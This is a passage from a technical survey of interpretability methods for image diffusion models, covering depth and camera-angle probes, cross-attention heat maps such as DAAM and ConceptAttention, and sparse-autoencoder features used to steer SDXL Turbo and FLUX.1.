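Better labels remove part of this problem. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used annotated real photographs. They averaged Stable Diffusion's activations over each of two regions and trained a linear classifier on the difference to tell which region was farther away. It scored 99.6 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Scores were 95.4 for matching objects to shadows, but only 84.8 for recognizing parts of one object separated by something in front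 and 83.6 for telling whether two regions were made of the same material.

DINOv2, a vision network that doesn't generate images, scored 99.7 on depth, at least as high as Stable Diffusion. Readable depth is therefore common in large vision models, not specific to image generators. Zhan and colleagues compared their scores with guessing rather than with a simple rule such as "the lower region is nearer", so position in the frame may account for some of the result.

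A strong probe may also compute the answer itself. MiDaS computes depth from pixels, so a probe of similar power would find depth in any faithful copy of the picture. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models, proposed testing for this with control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its scores on the real task and the control task. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low. Chen and colleagues ran no control task, but their probes were linear, worked on new pictures and did poorly on the random network, so the probes were unlikely to be computing depth themselves.

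Moving the object partly answers the objection by showing that later layers respond to the probe's direction. It doesn't establish what the direction represents, because an object might also move if the direction represented "in focus" or "draws attention".

As with other steering results, the unedited network may place objects in a different way, and gradient descent may reach activations that never occur in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common editing methods push a language model's activations outside their normal range. They also built small examples in which an edit produces the expected behavior through a normally inactive pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that when such pathways were planted in pretrained models, optimized edits used them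 if they were the easier way to produce the behavior. Chen and colleagues also optimized their edits, and they did not report how far the edited activations were from ordinary ones.

### Newer models and the direction of the camera

Some geometry that can be read from newer models' activations has proved much harder to control. Hong and colleagues steered Wan 2.1 through a trained readout, using a method similar to Chen and colleagues'. They could change colors and some shapes, but a sphere they added gradually dissolved in later steps.

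*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) studied camera direction in eight vision models, including the diffusion transformers PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and DiT-XL/2. In the test scenes, the camera moved around a red and a blue sphere whose centers stayed at the same two pixels. Linear readouts of the three diffusion transformers recovered the camera angle to within 4 to 7 degrees. But a small network given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows did slightly better, at 3.6 degrees, so accuracy alone couldn't show that the models represent anything beyond such cues.

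Ding then tested camera positions outside the range used to train the readouts. The measurement-based network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the error of PixArt-α's readout stayed at 6.5 degrees and that of Stable Diffusion 3's rose to 22. This is a harder test than comparison with a random network, because the measurement-based network can already do the task. The advantage did not extend to scanned household objects, for which both diffusion models' readouts were off by more than 90 degrees outside the training range.

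In PixArt-α, much of the information about viewing angle passes through a two-dimensional plane in the activations of one block. Removing the variation in this plane raised the readout error at the next block from 7 to 37 degrees, while removing a similar amount of variation along other directions raised it only to 9. But when Ding changed the activations in this plane during generation to encode a turn of 90 or 180 degrees, the view turned by at most 7 degrees. In another experiment, Ding adjusted the noisy image until the readout gave an angle close to the target, but the spheres in the picture changed color and the viewpoint stayed the same.

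The readout covered only the spheres, so the adjustment was concentrated on them. They filled 5% of the compressed image but received 42% of the gradient. The viewpoint also depends on the floor, the shadows and the background. Chen and colleagues' probes covered every position in the image, so their edits could change the object and its surroundings together. This may be why their pictures changed along with the probe's output and Ding's did not.

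## Heat maps that locate a word in the image

The depth and foreground probes needed labels and training. Cross-attention can provide a map for each word of the prompt without either, because the network already computes how much weight each image position gives each word. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined these weights into one heat map per word for Stable Diffusion. Its method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), is still a common baseline.

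### From attention weights to a map

Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which carry out the same operation in parallel with different learned weights. In one head, position $i$ with query $q_i$ gives word $w$ with key $k_w$ the weight

$$A_{i,w} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_w/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{u}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{u}/\sqrt d)} .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax runs over all words $u$ in the prompt, so the weights at each position add up to 1. The weights for one word, laid out on the image grid, form that head's map of the word. Layers of the U-Net have grids of different sizes, so DAAM enlarges every map to the size of the picture and adds them up over all denoising steps $t$, layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

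$$D_w = \sum_{t,\ell,h}\operatorname{Up}\big(A^{(t,\ell,h)}_{w}\big).$$

To get an outline, DAAM keeps the positions where $D_w$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its own maximum.

This example uses a picture with four positions, a prompt with only the words "dog" and "ball", and two heads. The match scores in the table are the values of $q_i\cdot k_w/\sqrt d$ in head 1.

| Position | Match with "dog", "ball" | Weight on "dog", head 1 | Weight on "dog", head 2 | Sum for "dog" |
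|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dog's head | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| 2, dog's body | 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 3, ball | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 4, grass | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With $\tau = 0.4$, the cutoff is 0.59, so the outline for "dog" includes the grass. The grass matches neither word, but its weights must still add up to 1, so each word gets half. Real prompts contain more words, as well as start and padding tokens that can absorb some of this weight.

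Tang and colleagues chose attention partly for practical reasons. Gradient methods would have needed a backward pass through all the steps for every pixel, and even small changes to the input produced a very different picture.

### Fit to the objects in the picture

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, then traced the named objects by hand. They scored the maps against these outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. DAAM averaged 60.7% on the ordinary captions and 58.3% on the swapped ones. Marking the whole image as the object scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline objects from text, scored about 71%. They also asked people to rate the maps for words without a clear outline. The ratings were close to "good"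 for verbs and adjectives and closer to "fair" for adverbs and numerals.

Adding up the maps from all heads mixes useful ones with less useful ones. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to animals and generated 100 pictures from prompts such as "photo of a monkey". The 30 most relevant heads scored 78%, all heads together 75%, and the 30 least relevant 62%. The 62% is surprisingly high, but such pictures have one obvious subject, so a map can outline it fairly well without being specific to the word.

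### Concept tokens in FLUX.1

A U-Net's word vectors stay fixed, so a map is easy to compute even for a word that isn't in the prompt. In FLUX.1, the word vectors change from block to block, so an extra word would have to go through the same blocks, which would change the image.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, avoided this by letting information flow to the extra words but not back from them:

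1. The user lists some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a vector, called a concept token.
2. In every block with separate text and image streams, the concept tokens go through the same learned matrices as the prompt, which give each one a query, a key and a value.
3. Each concept token attends to the image tokens and to the other concept tokens. The weighted mix of their values is its attention output, $o_c$.
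4. The image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, as in an ordinary run, so the picture stays the same.
5. The block updates the concept tokens with the weights it uses for the prompt and passes them to the next block.

The map for concept $c$ compares its output with the output $o_i$ of each image position:

$$M_{i,c} = \frac{\exp(o_i\cdot o_c)}{\sum_{b}\exp(o_i\cdot o_b)},$$

where $b$ runs over all the listed concepts. The method then averages these maps over several blocks and needs no training.

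An attention weight measures only how well two tokens match, whereas an attention output contains the content a token has gathered. The dot product $o_i\cdot o_c$ is therefore high where the image position and the concept have gathered similar content. The case for using outputs is mainly empirical. On one benchmark, maps from outputs scored an IoU of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for maps from attention weights and 29.7% for maps from values.

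Another experiment suggests why outputs work well. When the concept tokens attended to nothing, the score was only 35.7%. It rose to 62.0% when they attended to the image, and to 71.0% when they also attended to each other. The vector compared with the image therefore includes content from the dog in this particular picture as well as a fixed meaning of "dog", which probably makes the dog easier to find. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention among the concepts makes them overlap less.

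### Segmentation scores

For the main tests, Helbling and colleagues added noise to real photographs, up to about the middle of the noise schedule, and ran them through FLUX.1 schnell. They used 4,276 photographs from ImageNet-Segmentation, most with one central object, and two sets from Pascal VOC, one of 930 photographs with a single class of object in each and one of 1,449 with several.

For the single-object sets, they assumed the class was known and listed it with a few background words, such as "grass" and "sky". Each method marked the positions that scored above the average for its map. For the multi-object set, each position was labeled with its highest-scoring concept. The comparison included attention maps from diffusion models; DINO, a vision network that gets no class name; and TextSpan and TransInterp, two methods for interpreting CLIP.

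| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation, IoU (%) | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Cross-attention weights, FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| TransInterp, CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 | – |
| TextSpan, CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |

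ConceptAttention scored highest on all three sets, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Mean average precision needs no cutoff and is higher when a map ranks object positions above background ones. On ImageNet-Segmentation, ConceptAttention scored 90.5 by this measure, DAAM with Stable Diffusion XL 88.8, and FLUX.1's attention weights 87.2. The attention weights therefore rank positions almost as well as ConceptAttention does, and much of the gap in IoU probably comes from using each map's average as the cutoff.

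DINO came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation without being given the name of the object to find. The multi-object set better tests whether a map is specific to its word, and ConceptAttention led by a wide margin there.

These scores show that FLUX.1's activations distinguish objects in noisy photographs, but they are weaker evidence about how a prompt word shapes a new picture. A concept token cannot affect the image, so its map shows only where the image resembles the concept.

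### Blocks that carry a style or a character

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, used attention to find the blocks that matter most for a given artist, character or place. They measured how much word $w$ adds to image position $i$ in a block:

$$\operatorname{cont}_{i,w} = \Big\lVert \sum_h A^h_{i,w}\, v^h_w W^h_o \Big\rVert .$$

Here $v^h_w$ is the word's value vector in head $h$, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the head's result into an addition to the image activation. Unlike a heat map, this measure accounts for the size of the vector the word supplies. With a single head, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4.

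They averaged the contribution over positions, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they paired prompts such as "the Batman walking through a desert" with neutral versions such as "a character walking through a desert". They generated each picture from the original prompt but fed the neutral version to the highest-ranked blocks. If information about Batman enters through those blocks, Batman should disappear. They judged the results with CLIP and used a separate vision-language model to check whether the concept was present. For artists, they also used CSD, a measure of style similarity.

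The test covered 1,108 artists and 171 other concepts in PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX.1 (57) and SANA (10). The important blocks were in a narrow part of SANA but more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX.1, changing the prompt in two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while animals were much harder to remove. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but Van Gogh's took around 12. Abstract styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed ones, though this pattern came from asking GPT-4o to compare lists of artists.

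The swap is good causal evidence because it changes only the text that certain blocks receive. But it shows only where information about Batman enters the image, which may not be where the network stores Batman's appearance. An earlier block could pass on Batman's identity, and later blocks could then supply the details.

The ranking is also approximate. Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, and the best run reduced style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767. The six highest-ranked blocks reduced it to 0.778. Computing the ranking was about 28 times faster than trying every run.

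### How the list of words changes the map

A heat map covers only the words someone supplies, and the softmax divides each position's weight among them. In the example above, "dog" had a weight of 0.50 at the grass position in head 1. Adding the word "grass", with a match score of 2 at that position, reduces the weight on "dog" to 0.11, although the picture and its match with "dog" stay the same. In ConceptAttention, listing only one concept would give it a weight of 1 everywhere.

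Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measured this effect by giving ConceptAttention the names of all the Pascal VOC classes. Its IoU on single-object images was 64.5%, compared with 76.5% in the original test with a short list, though other settings may also have differed. They then averaged each concept's map over many subsets of the list, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. This raised IoU to 76.8% on single-object images and from 47.6% to 55.3% on images with several objects.

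Averaging makes a map less dependent on the other words but can't reveal a concept that nobody listed. (Maps of sparse-autoencoder features don't have this limitation, because the features come from the activations and get their names afterwards.)

Another problem is that DAAM outlines every word, however weak its attention, because the cutoff is a fraction of that word's own maximum. Tang and colleagues also rescaled the colors for each map they displayed, and they warn that a comma's map can look bright even though its values are small.

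### Attention and effect

The position of a bright region doesn't show what information the word supplies there. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" in one run and "wooden" in another, keeping all the cross-attention maps from the original run. The layout stayed much the same, but the shed turned gray with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". All three pictures had the same maps, so the differences came from the content of the word vectors.

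Some of that content may also have come from a different word. A text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "shed" can contain information about rust. The map for "rusty" would miss any rust that came from the vector for "shed".

High attention is also a poor guide to whether a token matters to the picture. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the token that received the most attention in each head of Stable Diffusion 3 at each step, and blocked attention to it. In a middle layer, these tokens received nearly a tenth of all attention. Blocking them for 553 prompts had no detectable effect on CLIP's measure of how well the pictures matched the prompts.

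However, blocking the most-attended token did change the pictures. In a version of the test that blocked the same token in every head, it changed them about six times as much as blocking a random token. The most-attended tokens therefore affected how the scene looked but weren't needed for it to match the prompt. Almost all of them were text tokens, but Wu and Summa didn't determine whether they were meaningful words or padding. The result doesn't show that the model could draw a dog without attending to "dog", and CLIP may miss small errors.

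Individual heads can matter much more than a summed map suggests. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that blocking one head's attention to the object words reduced object shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, while blocking other heads had little effect. DAAM would give that head's map the same weight as all the others.

### Randomization tests

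The random-weights control that Chen and colleagues used for their probes also works for heat maps. If a map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Another check is to retrain the network on shuffled labels and see whether the map changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, calls both checks necessary but not sufficient, and notes that guided backpropagation, an older method for image classifiers, failed the random-weights check.

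No test of this kind appears to have been published for DAAM or ConceptAttention. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) found that random weights destroyed its attention maps, but it studied an image classifier and used a different method that is also called DAAM. A useful test for diffusion models would randomize the network's weights and keep the same noisy photograph as input, to show how much of an object's outline comes from the photograph alone.

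### Plausible maps of wrong pictures

A heat map can accurately show where the model used a word even when the image is wrong. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both an animal and a computer mouse. In Park, Ko and colleagues' analysis, the DAAM map for "mouse" correctly covered both, but it didn't show that the model had used two meanings of the word. The attention heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and those most relevant to electronics highlighted only the device. This single example shows how adding the heads' maps together can hide the cause of an error.

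Maps can still help find failures. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts naming two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 72–78% of pictures when the two words' maps had an IoU of 40% or less, but in only 10–36% when the IoU was 60% or more. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses cross-attention maps from early steps to predict the quality of the finished image, and reports that scattered or unstable maps tend to accompany badly drawn objects.

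But neither pattern is reliable enough to confirm that a particular picture is correct, since more than a fifth of the pictures with little overlap were wrong. The word vectors may contain a more direct sign of a missing object. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained probes on these vectors to detect whether the object a word names is present. For "a photo of a car and a book", the probes' estimates that each object was present rose as that object took shape.

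## Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

ConceptAttention can map only the words that someone lists for it. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which need no such list, on activations from the denoising network of SDXL Turbo. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, had already trained one, but on CLIP's image embeddings, which a separate diffusion model turned back into pictures.

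### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation $h$ and gives every feature in the dictionary a strength:

$$s = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and the two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then removes any negative score among those $k$. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

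$$h' = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_\rho s_\rho f_\rho .$$

Each $f_\rho$ is a vector of length one, and these vectors are the features.

In a two-dimensional example, a dictionary has three features, $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(0,1)$ and $f_3=(0.6,0.8)$. The encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the activation, and both offsets are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. With $k=1$, only $f_3$ remains, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. With $k=2$, $f_2$ also remains, and the decoder returns (3, 8) because both features account for the same vertical component. The encoder therefore can't just reuse the decoder's directions. In SDXL Turbo's autoencoders, the encoder and decoder weights started out equal but could diverge during training.

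Training minimizes the squared distance between $h$ and $h'$. TopK already limits the number of active features, so the loss needs no separate penalty for using too many.

A feature that never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error gives it no push to improve. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead once it had stayed at zero for 10 million training vectors, and added a second term to the loss:

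$$L = \lVert h-h'\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert h-h'_{\text{aux}}\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h'_{\text{aux}}$ is a reconstruction from the 256 highest-scoring dead features, which gives them a training signal. No dead features remained at the end of training. Daujotas did not reset unused features during training, and about 105,000 of the 163,840 features in that dictionary died.

### Recording four blocks

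The training data came from one-step SDXL Turbo runs on 1.5 million captions from LAION-COCO, a public collection of image descriptions. At each position $(i,j)$, the team recorded what a transformer block adds to the residual stream:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij} - D^{\text{in}}_{ij}.$$

The chosen blocks work on a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers per position, which gives 256 vectors per picture and 384 million per block across all pictures. Each block has its own autoencoder, which treats all positions alike, so a feature has the same direction wherever it appears. The main dictionaries have 5,120 features, four times the length of the vectors.

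The team chose four of the 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention by removing each block's addition in turn and looking at how the picture changed. They later measured the change on 20 prompts with LPIPS, a distance between images based on a vision network's activations, which is zero for identical images. Removing any of the four chosen blocks gave an average distance between 0.35 and 0.52, compared with 0.16 to 0.28 for the other seven. However, removing some of the U-Net's convolutional blocks had larger effects, up to 0.85, so the dictionaries cover only part of the computation that shapes the picture.

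### Sparsity against accuracy

A small $k$ makes each activation easier to interpret but loses more of it. The table gives the explained variance for each of the four blocks, meaning the percentage of the activations' variation that the reconstructions reproduce. Each block's name shows whether it belongs to the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid ("down"), the bottleneck ("mid") or the half that expands the grid ("up").

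| Active features, dictionary size | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 640 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| 5 of 5,120 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| 10 of 5,120 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| 20 of 640 | 69.9 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| 20 of 5,120 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

A larger dictionary can partly make up for a smaller $k$. In down.2.1, five features from the large dictionary explain almost as much variance as 20 from the small one. Explained variance kept rising as $k$ increased to 160, the highest value tested.

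Explained variance means little without $k$, the number of active features, since an autoencoder with no limit on $k$ could copy its input and reveal nothing. Daujotas reports 88% explained variance but not $k$, so the figure can't be compared with those in the table.

The part of the activation that the features don't explain also affects the picture. When Surkov and colleagues replaced the output of down.2.1 with its reconstruction from ten features, the LPIPS distance from the original picture was 0.26, compared with 0.51 when they removed the output altogether. The two figures come from different prompts, and the team calls the deviations minor, but ten features evidently miss much of what this block contributes. For their edits, they therefore kept the original activation and added feature directions to it.

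The illustrated features come from dictionaries with $k=10$, but the best measurements of causal effects come from the main benchmark, which used dictionaries with $k=160$. A feature that shares a position with 159 others may be harder to name than one that shares it with nine.

### From a direction to a name

Running the encoder at all 256 positions gives each feature a 16 × 16 grid of strengths, $S^\rho$. The feature's map is this grid enlarged to 512 × 512 pixels, so that each cell covers a 32 × 32 square. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features at each position, so a feature can disappear from its map at a position where $k$ others score higher, even if its own score is unchanged.

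To find a feature's top examples, the team averaged its map over all positions,

$$a_\rho = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i,j} S^\rho_{ij},$$

and sorted the generated pictures by this average. The rule favors features that cover a large area. A strength of 10 at four positions averages 0.16, while a strength of 1 at 64 positions averages 0.25, so a picture with a small, clear example can rank below one with a large, faint one.

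GPT-4o then wrote the descriptions. For each feature, it received 14 pictures: five in which the feature was inactive, four with increasing activation, and the five with the highest activation. It also received a second version of each of the last nine, with the regions where the feature was weak or inactive faded out. GPT-4o had to describe the common element in at most 15 words.

The published descriptions cover the first ten and last ten features of down.2.1. The autoencoder starts from random weights, so feature numbering is arbitrary and these 20 are effectively a random sample. Most descriptions name a recognizable kind of thing, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" or "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". A few are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The team found GPT-4o's descriptions unsatisfactory for the other three blocks.

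A second measure of nameability doesn't need descriptions. It is the average CLIP similarity between pairs of pictures, using ten drawn at random from each feature's top 5%. It averaged 0.76 over features in down.2.1 and 0.70 to 0.74 in the other blocks, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons (units inside the blocks' fully connected layers). Random pictures scored 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt 0.89. In down.2.1, the 50 leading principal components, the kind of direction that Haas and colleagues used for faces, scored 0.66.

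The sparse features are therefore more specific than the alternatives by this measure, but the measure is biased. CLIP compares whole pictures, so a feature for kitchens will score higher than an equally precise feature for the left edge of an object. The measure also covers only strong activations, and a feature that is specific when strongly active can respond to unrelated things when weakly active.

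### Switching a feature on in one region

To add a feature, the team chose where it should appear and added its direction there:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}f_\rho, \qquad A = \alpha M .$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the demonstration program SAEPaint, the user draws the mask with a brush. If they brush over a cat's face and pick feature 4977 of up.0.1, the program adds the same vector at every brushed position and the face takes on tiger stripes. Most of the rest of the picture stays the same.

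Another version scales a feature that is already active by setting $A_{ij}=\beta S^\rho_{ij}$. Setting $\beta=-1$ exactly cancels the feature's contribution. This would be the most direct test of whether an ordinary run relies on the feature, but the published examples use values much further from zero. In a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the team set $\beta$ to −6 in down.2.1 and to −16 in mid.0. At −6, the edit cancels the feature and then pushes the activation five times as far in the opposite direction. The strings of lights behind the sloth disappeared, but such a strong edit is weak evidence that this feature produced the lights in the unedited picture.

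Some features in the sloth picture were easy to interpret from their top examples but did not have the expected effect when scaled. Of the nine most active features of up.0.0, six had the expected effect, including the features for suit buttons, collars and the lower jaw of an animal. The other three did not, although the top examples of one clearly showed pavilions and those of another clearly showed the right-hand part of the image.

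In a third test, the team tried to isolate individual features by running the network with an empty prompt and replacing everything a block adds with a single feature at every position. The features of down.2.1 often produced related objects and scenes, while those of up.0.1 produced textures. The other blocks still contributed to these images, so the test did not isolate the features completely.

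### A division of labor between blocks

From these experiments, Surkov and colleagues proposed a role for each block.

| Block | LPIPS distance when removed | Proposed role | Active features in the sloth picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.51 | Composition | Strings of lights, tents, people in the background |
| mid.0 | 0.35 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | Lower right of a face, chests, left border of the main object |
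| up.0.0 | 0.40 | Local detail | Suit buttons, collars, lower jaws |
| up.0.1 | 0.52 | Color, texture and style | Shadow, blue and orange tones, gray hair |

SDXL users already called down.2.1 the composition block and up.0.1 the style block. Removing down.2.1 changes the framing and the size and orientation of objects, while removing up.0.1 takes away most colors and textures. The sparse features give a more detailed account of what the blocks do, such as which particular objects down.2.1 can introduce. Other researchers had found that multi-step models determine layout first, then content, then material and style. In SDXL Turbo, the same order seems to appear across blocks within a single step.

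The roles are only approximate. Feature 4998, which turns a picture into a cartoon, belongs to down.2.1, although most people would call a cartoon a style. In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues describe the role of down.2.1 as "change style / add object".

The features in mid.0 had recognizable top examples, but most edits to them had very subtle effects. This is surprising after the face studies, because mid.0 is part of the U-Net's bottleneck. The subtle effects do fit the finding in *BK-SDM* that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can generate images for many prompts about as well with its entire middle stage removed.

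The spatial features in mid.0 also need information about position, which SDXL Turbo doesn't receive as an explicit input. Linear probes recovered a position's row and column from the input to each of the four blocks with 96% to 99% accuracy, so the information is available there.

### Moving features between two pictures

Hand-picked edits don't show how often features work, so the team built RIEBench, a benchmark that transfers features from one generation to another. It takes its prompts from PIEBench, an existing test for image editing, and covers nine kinds of edit. One example goes as follows:

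1. Generate two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a bird standing on top of a rock" and "a leopard standing on top of a rock". The bird picture is the one to edit.
2. Outline the bird and the leopard with Grounded SAM2, a system that finds the region a text describes.
3. Rank the features by how much more active they are inside the leopard's outline than inside the bird's.
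4. Generate the bird picture again, adding some of the leopard's features and subtracting some of the bird's in the masked region.
5. Measure how much closer the result is to the leopard prompt by CLIP similarity, and how far it has moved from the original bird picture by LPIPS.

A good edit raises the CLIP score a lot while keeping the LPIPS distance small. The team checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand and kept those in which both pictures matched their prompts and the outlines were correct. This left 296 pairs, ranging from 20 for pose changes to 47 for style changes. All runs used SDXL Turbo's four-step setting.

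They compared transferring 40 to 640 sparse features, 12,800 to 204,800 neurons, and the blocks' complete additions, averaged over the outlined region. The last method, dense steering, needs no dictionary.

Sparse features, neurons and dense steering did not differ significantly in most categories. Neurons did best at changing an object among edits that altered the picture strongly. Sparse features and dense steering were significantly more effective than neurons at changing content, color, material or style. No method worked well for changing pose.

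The sparse features matched the other methods with far fewer units, but the highest neuron count includes every neuron in the four blocks, ten times the number of sparse features. The small number of sparse features is also partly a result of the design, because TopK limits each position to 160 active features per block, or 640 in all.

Dense steering is the more informative comparison. As more sparse features are transferred, the edit approaches dense steering, apart from the reconstruction error. The dictionary therefore adds little ability to change the image. Its advantage is that researchers can see which features are transferred and leave some out, although this is less useful when an edit requires several hundred features.

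### Why the composition block was rarely selected

In RIEBench, up.0.1 supplied the most selected features for changes of color, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied the most for the other five kinds of edit. Both results fit the roles proposed for these blocks. But the ranking seldom selected features from down.2.1, even though removing this block changes the picture about as much as removing up.0.1, and single features from it had strong effects in SAEPaint. Surkov and colleagues call how seldom they were selected surprising.

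The ranking formula suggests an explanation. Within each block, a feature's score is the difference between two shares:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s^{\text{src}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{src}}_{\rho'}} - \frac{s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'} s^{\text{tgt}}_{\rho'}} .$$

$s^{\text{src}}_\rho$ is the feature's average strength in the outlined region of the picture that supplies the features, and $s^{\text{tgt}}_\rho$ is its strength in the picture to be edited. A feature that accounts for 3% of its block's activity in the leopard and 1% in the bird scores 0.02, while one that accounts for 10% and 2% scores 0.08.

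The formula does not measure a feature's effect on the image. The two pictures share their noise and most of their prompt, so much of their composition is the same, and features that describe the shared part cancel out. A block that spreads its activity over many features will also have smaller shares to compare. Down.2.1 could therefore be rarely selected and still have a strong effect. The team took mid.0's low count as a sign of low causal impact. The same caution applies there, though the subtle effects of direct edits to mid.0 also suggest low impact.

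### Deleted objects and changed poses

Deletion often failed because the object disappeared from the outlined region but reappeared elsewhere in the image. This happened, for example, when the team tried to remove the headphones from "a cat wearing headphones on a gray background" in FLUX.1 schnell. The edit subtracts features only inside the outline, but the prompt still contains the word "headphones", which can still affect every other position. The team suggests subtracting the features everywhere in the image as one remedy.

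Given this failure, a successful local edit shows only that a feature can control whether headphones appear at a given place. The feature may not control whether the model draws headphones at all.

The transfer fails on pose for a simpler reason. It averages each feature over the source region and adds the same vector at every masked position, but making a lying dog jump would require different changes to the legs, head and back. The failure therefore doesn't show that SDXL Turbo lacks features for pose.

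### More steps, and FLUX

The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but they also worked when generation took more steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout four-step generation with SDXL Turbo and 20-step generation with the original SDXL, and the set of active features stabilized quickly. Individual features also kept their meaning. In 25-step SDXL runs, for example, adding the tiger-texture feature still produced stripes. Edits that began later preserved more of the original picture, and the features of up.0.1 took effect later than those of down.2.1.

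This is useful in practice because one-step activations take much less compute to collect. It is more limited as evidence that the features are universal, because SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL and the two models probably share much of their internal organization. Surkov's team expects the dictionaries to also work on most of the roughly 8,700 public adaptations of SDXL, but reports no test of this.

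The team had to train a new dictionary for FLUX.1 schnell. They chose layer 18, which had larger activations than other layers and strong effects in preliminary tests. They ran one million prompts for a single step and recorded activations at a random tenth of the image positions. The dictionary has 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time. It transferred from one-step runs of schnell to four-step runs and to 25-step runs of FLUX.1 dev.

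Steering FLUX.1 took a stronger intervention. The best results came from adding a feature to the output of every layer from 18 onward, instead of to layer 18 alone. In the one-step version of RIEBench, these multi-layer edits did better than single-layer ones, and transferring neurons did not raise the CLIP score. The features clearly can change FLUX.1's pictures, but adding the same vector dozens of times is a large departure from an ordinary run, so it gives little evidence of what a feature at layer 18 does by itself.

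### Painting with groups of features

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, also studied SDXL Turbo in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025). It trained a new dictionary on down.2.1 and built Paint With Ember, a program in which users paint objects onto a canvas by changing that block's activations.

Goodfire's autoencoder has 10,240 features and uses BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of positions instead of at each one. An average of $k = 10$ features are active per position, but a complicated part of the picture can have more and a plain background fewer. Goodfire tried values of $k$ from 10 to 48 and found that 10 gave the best results, both in measurements and by eye.

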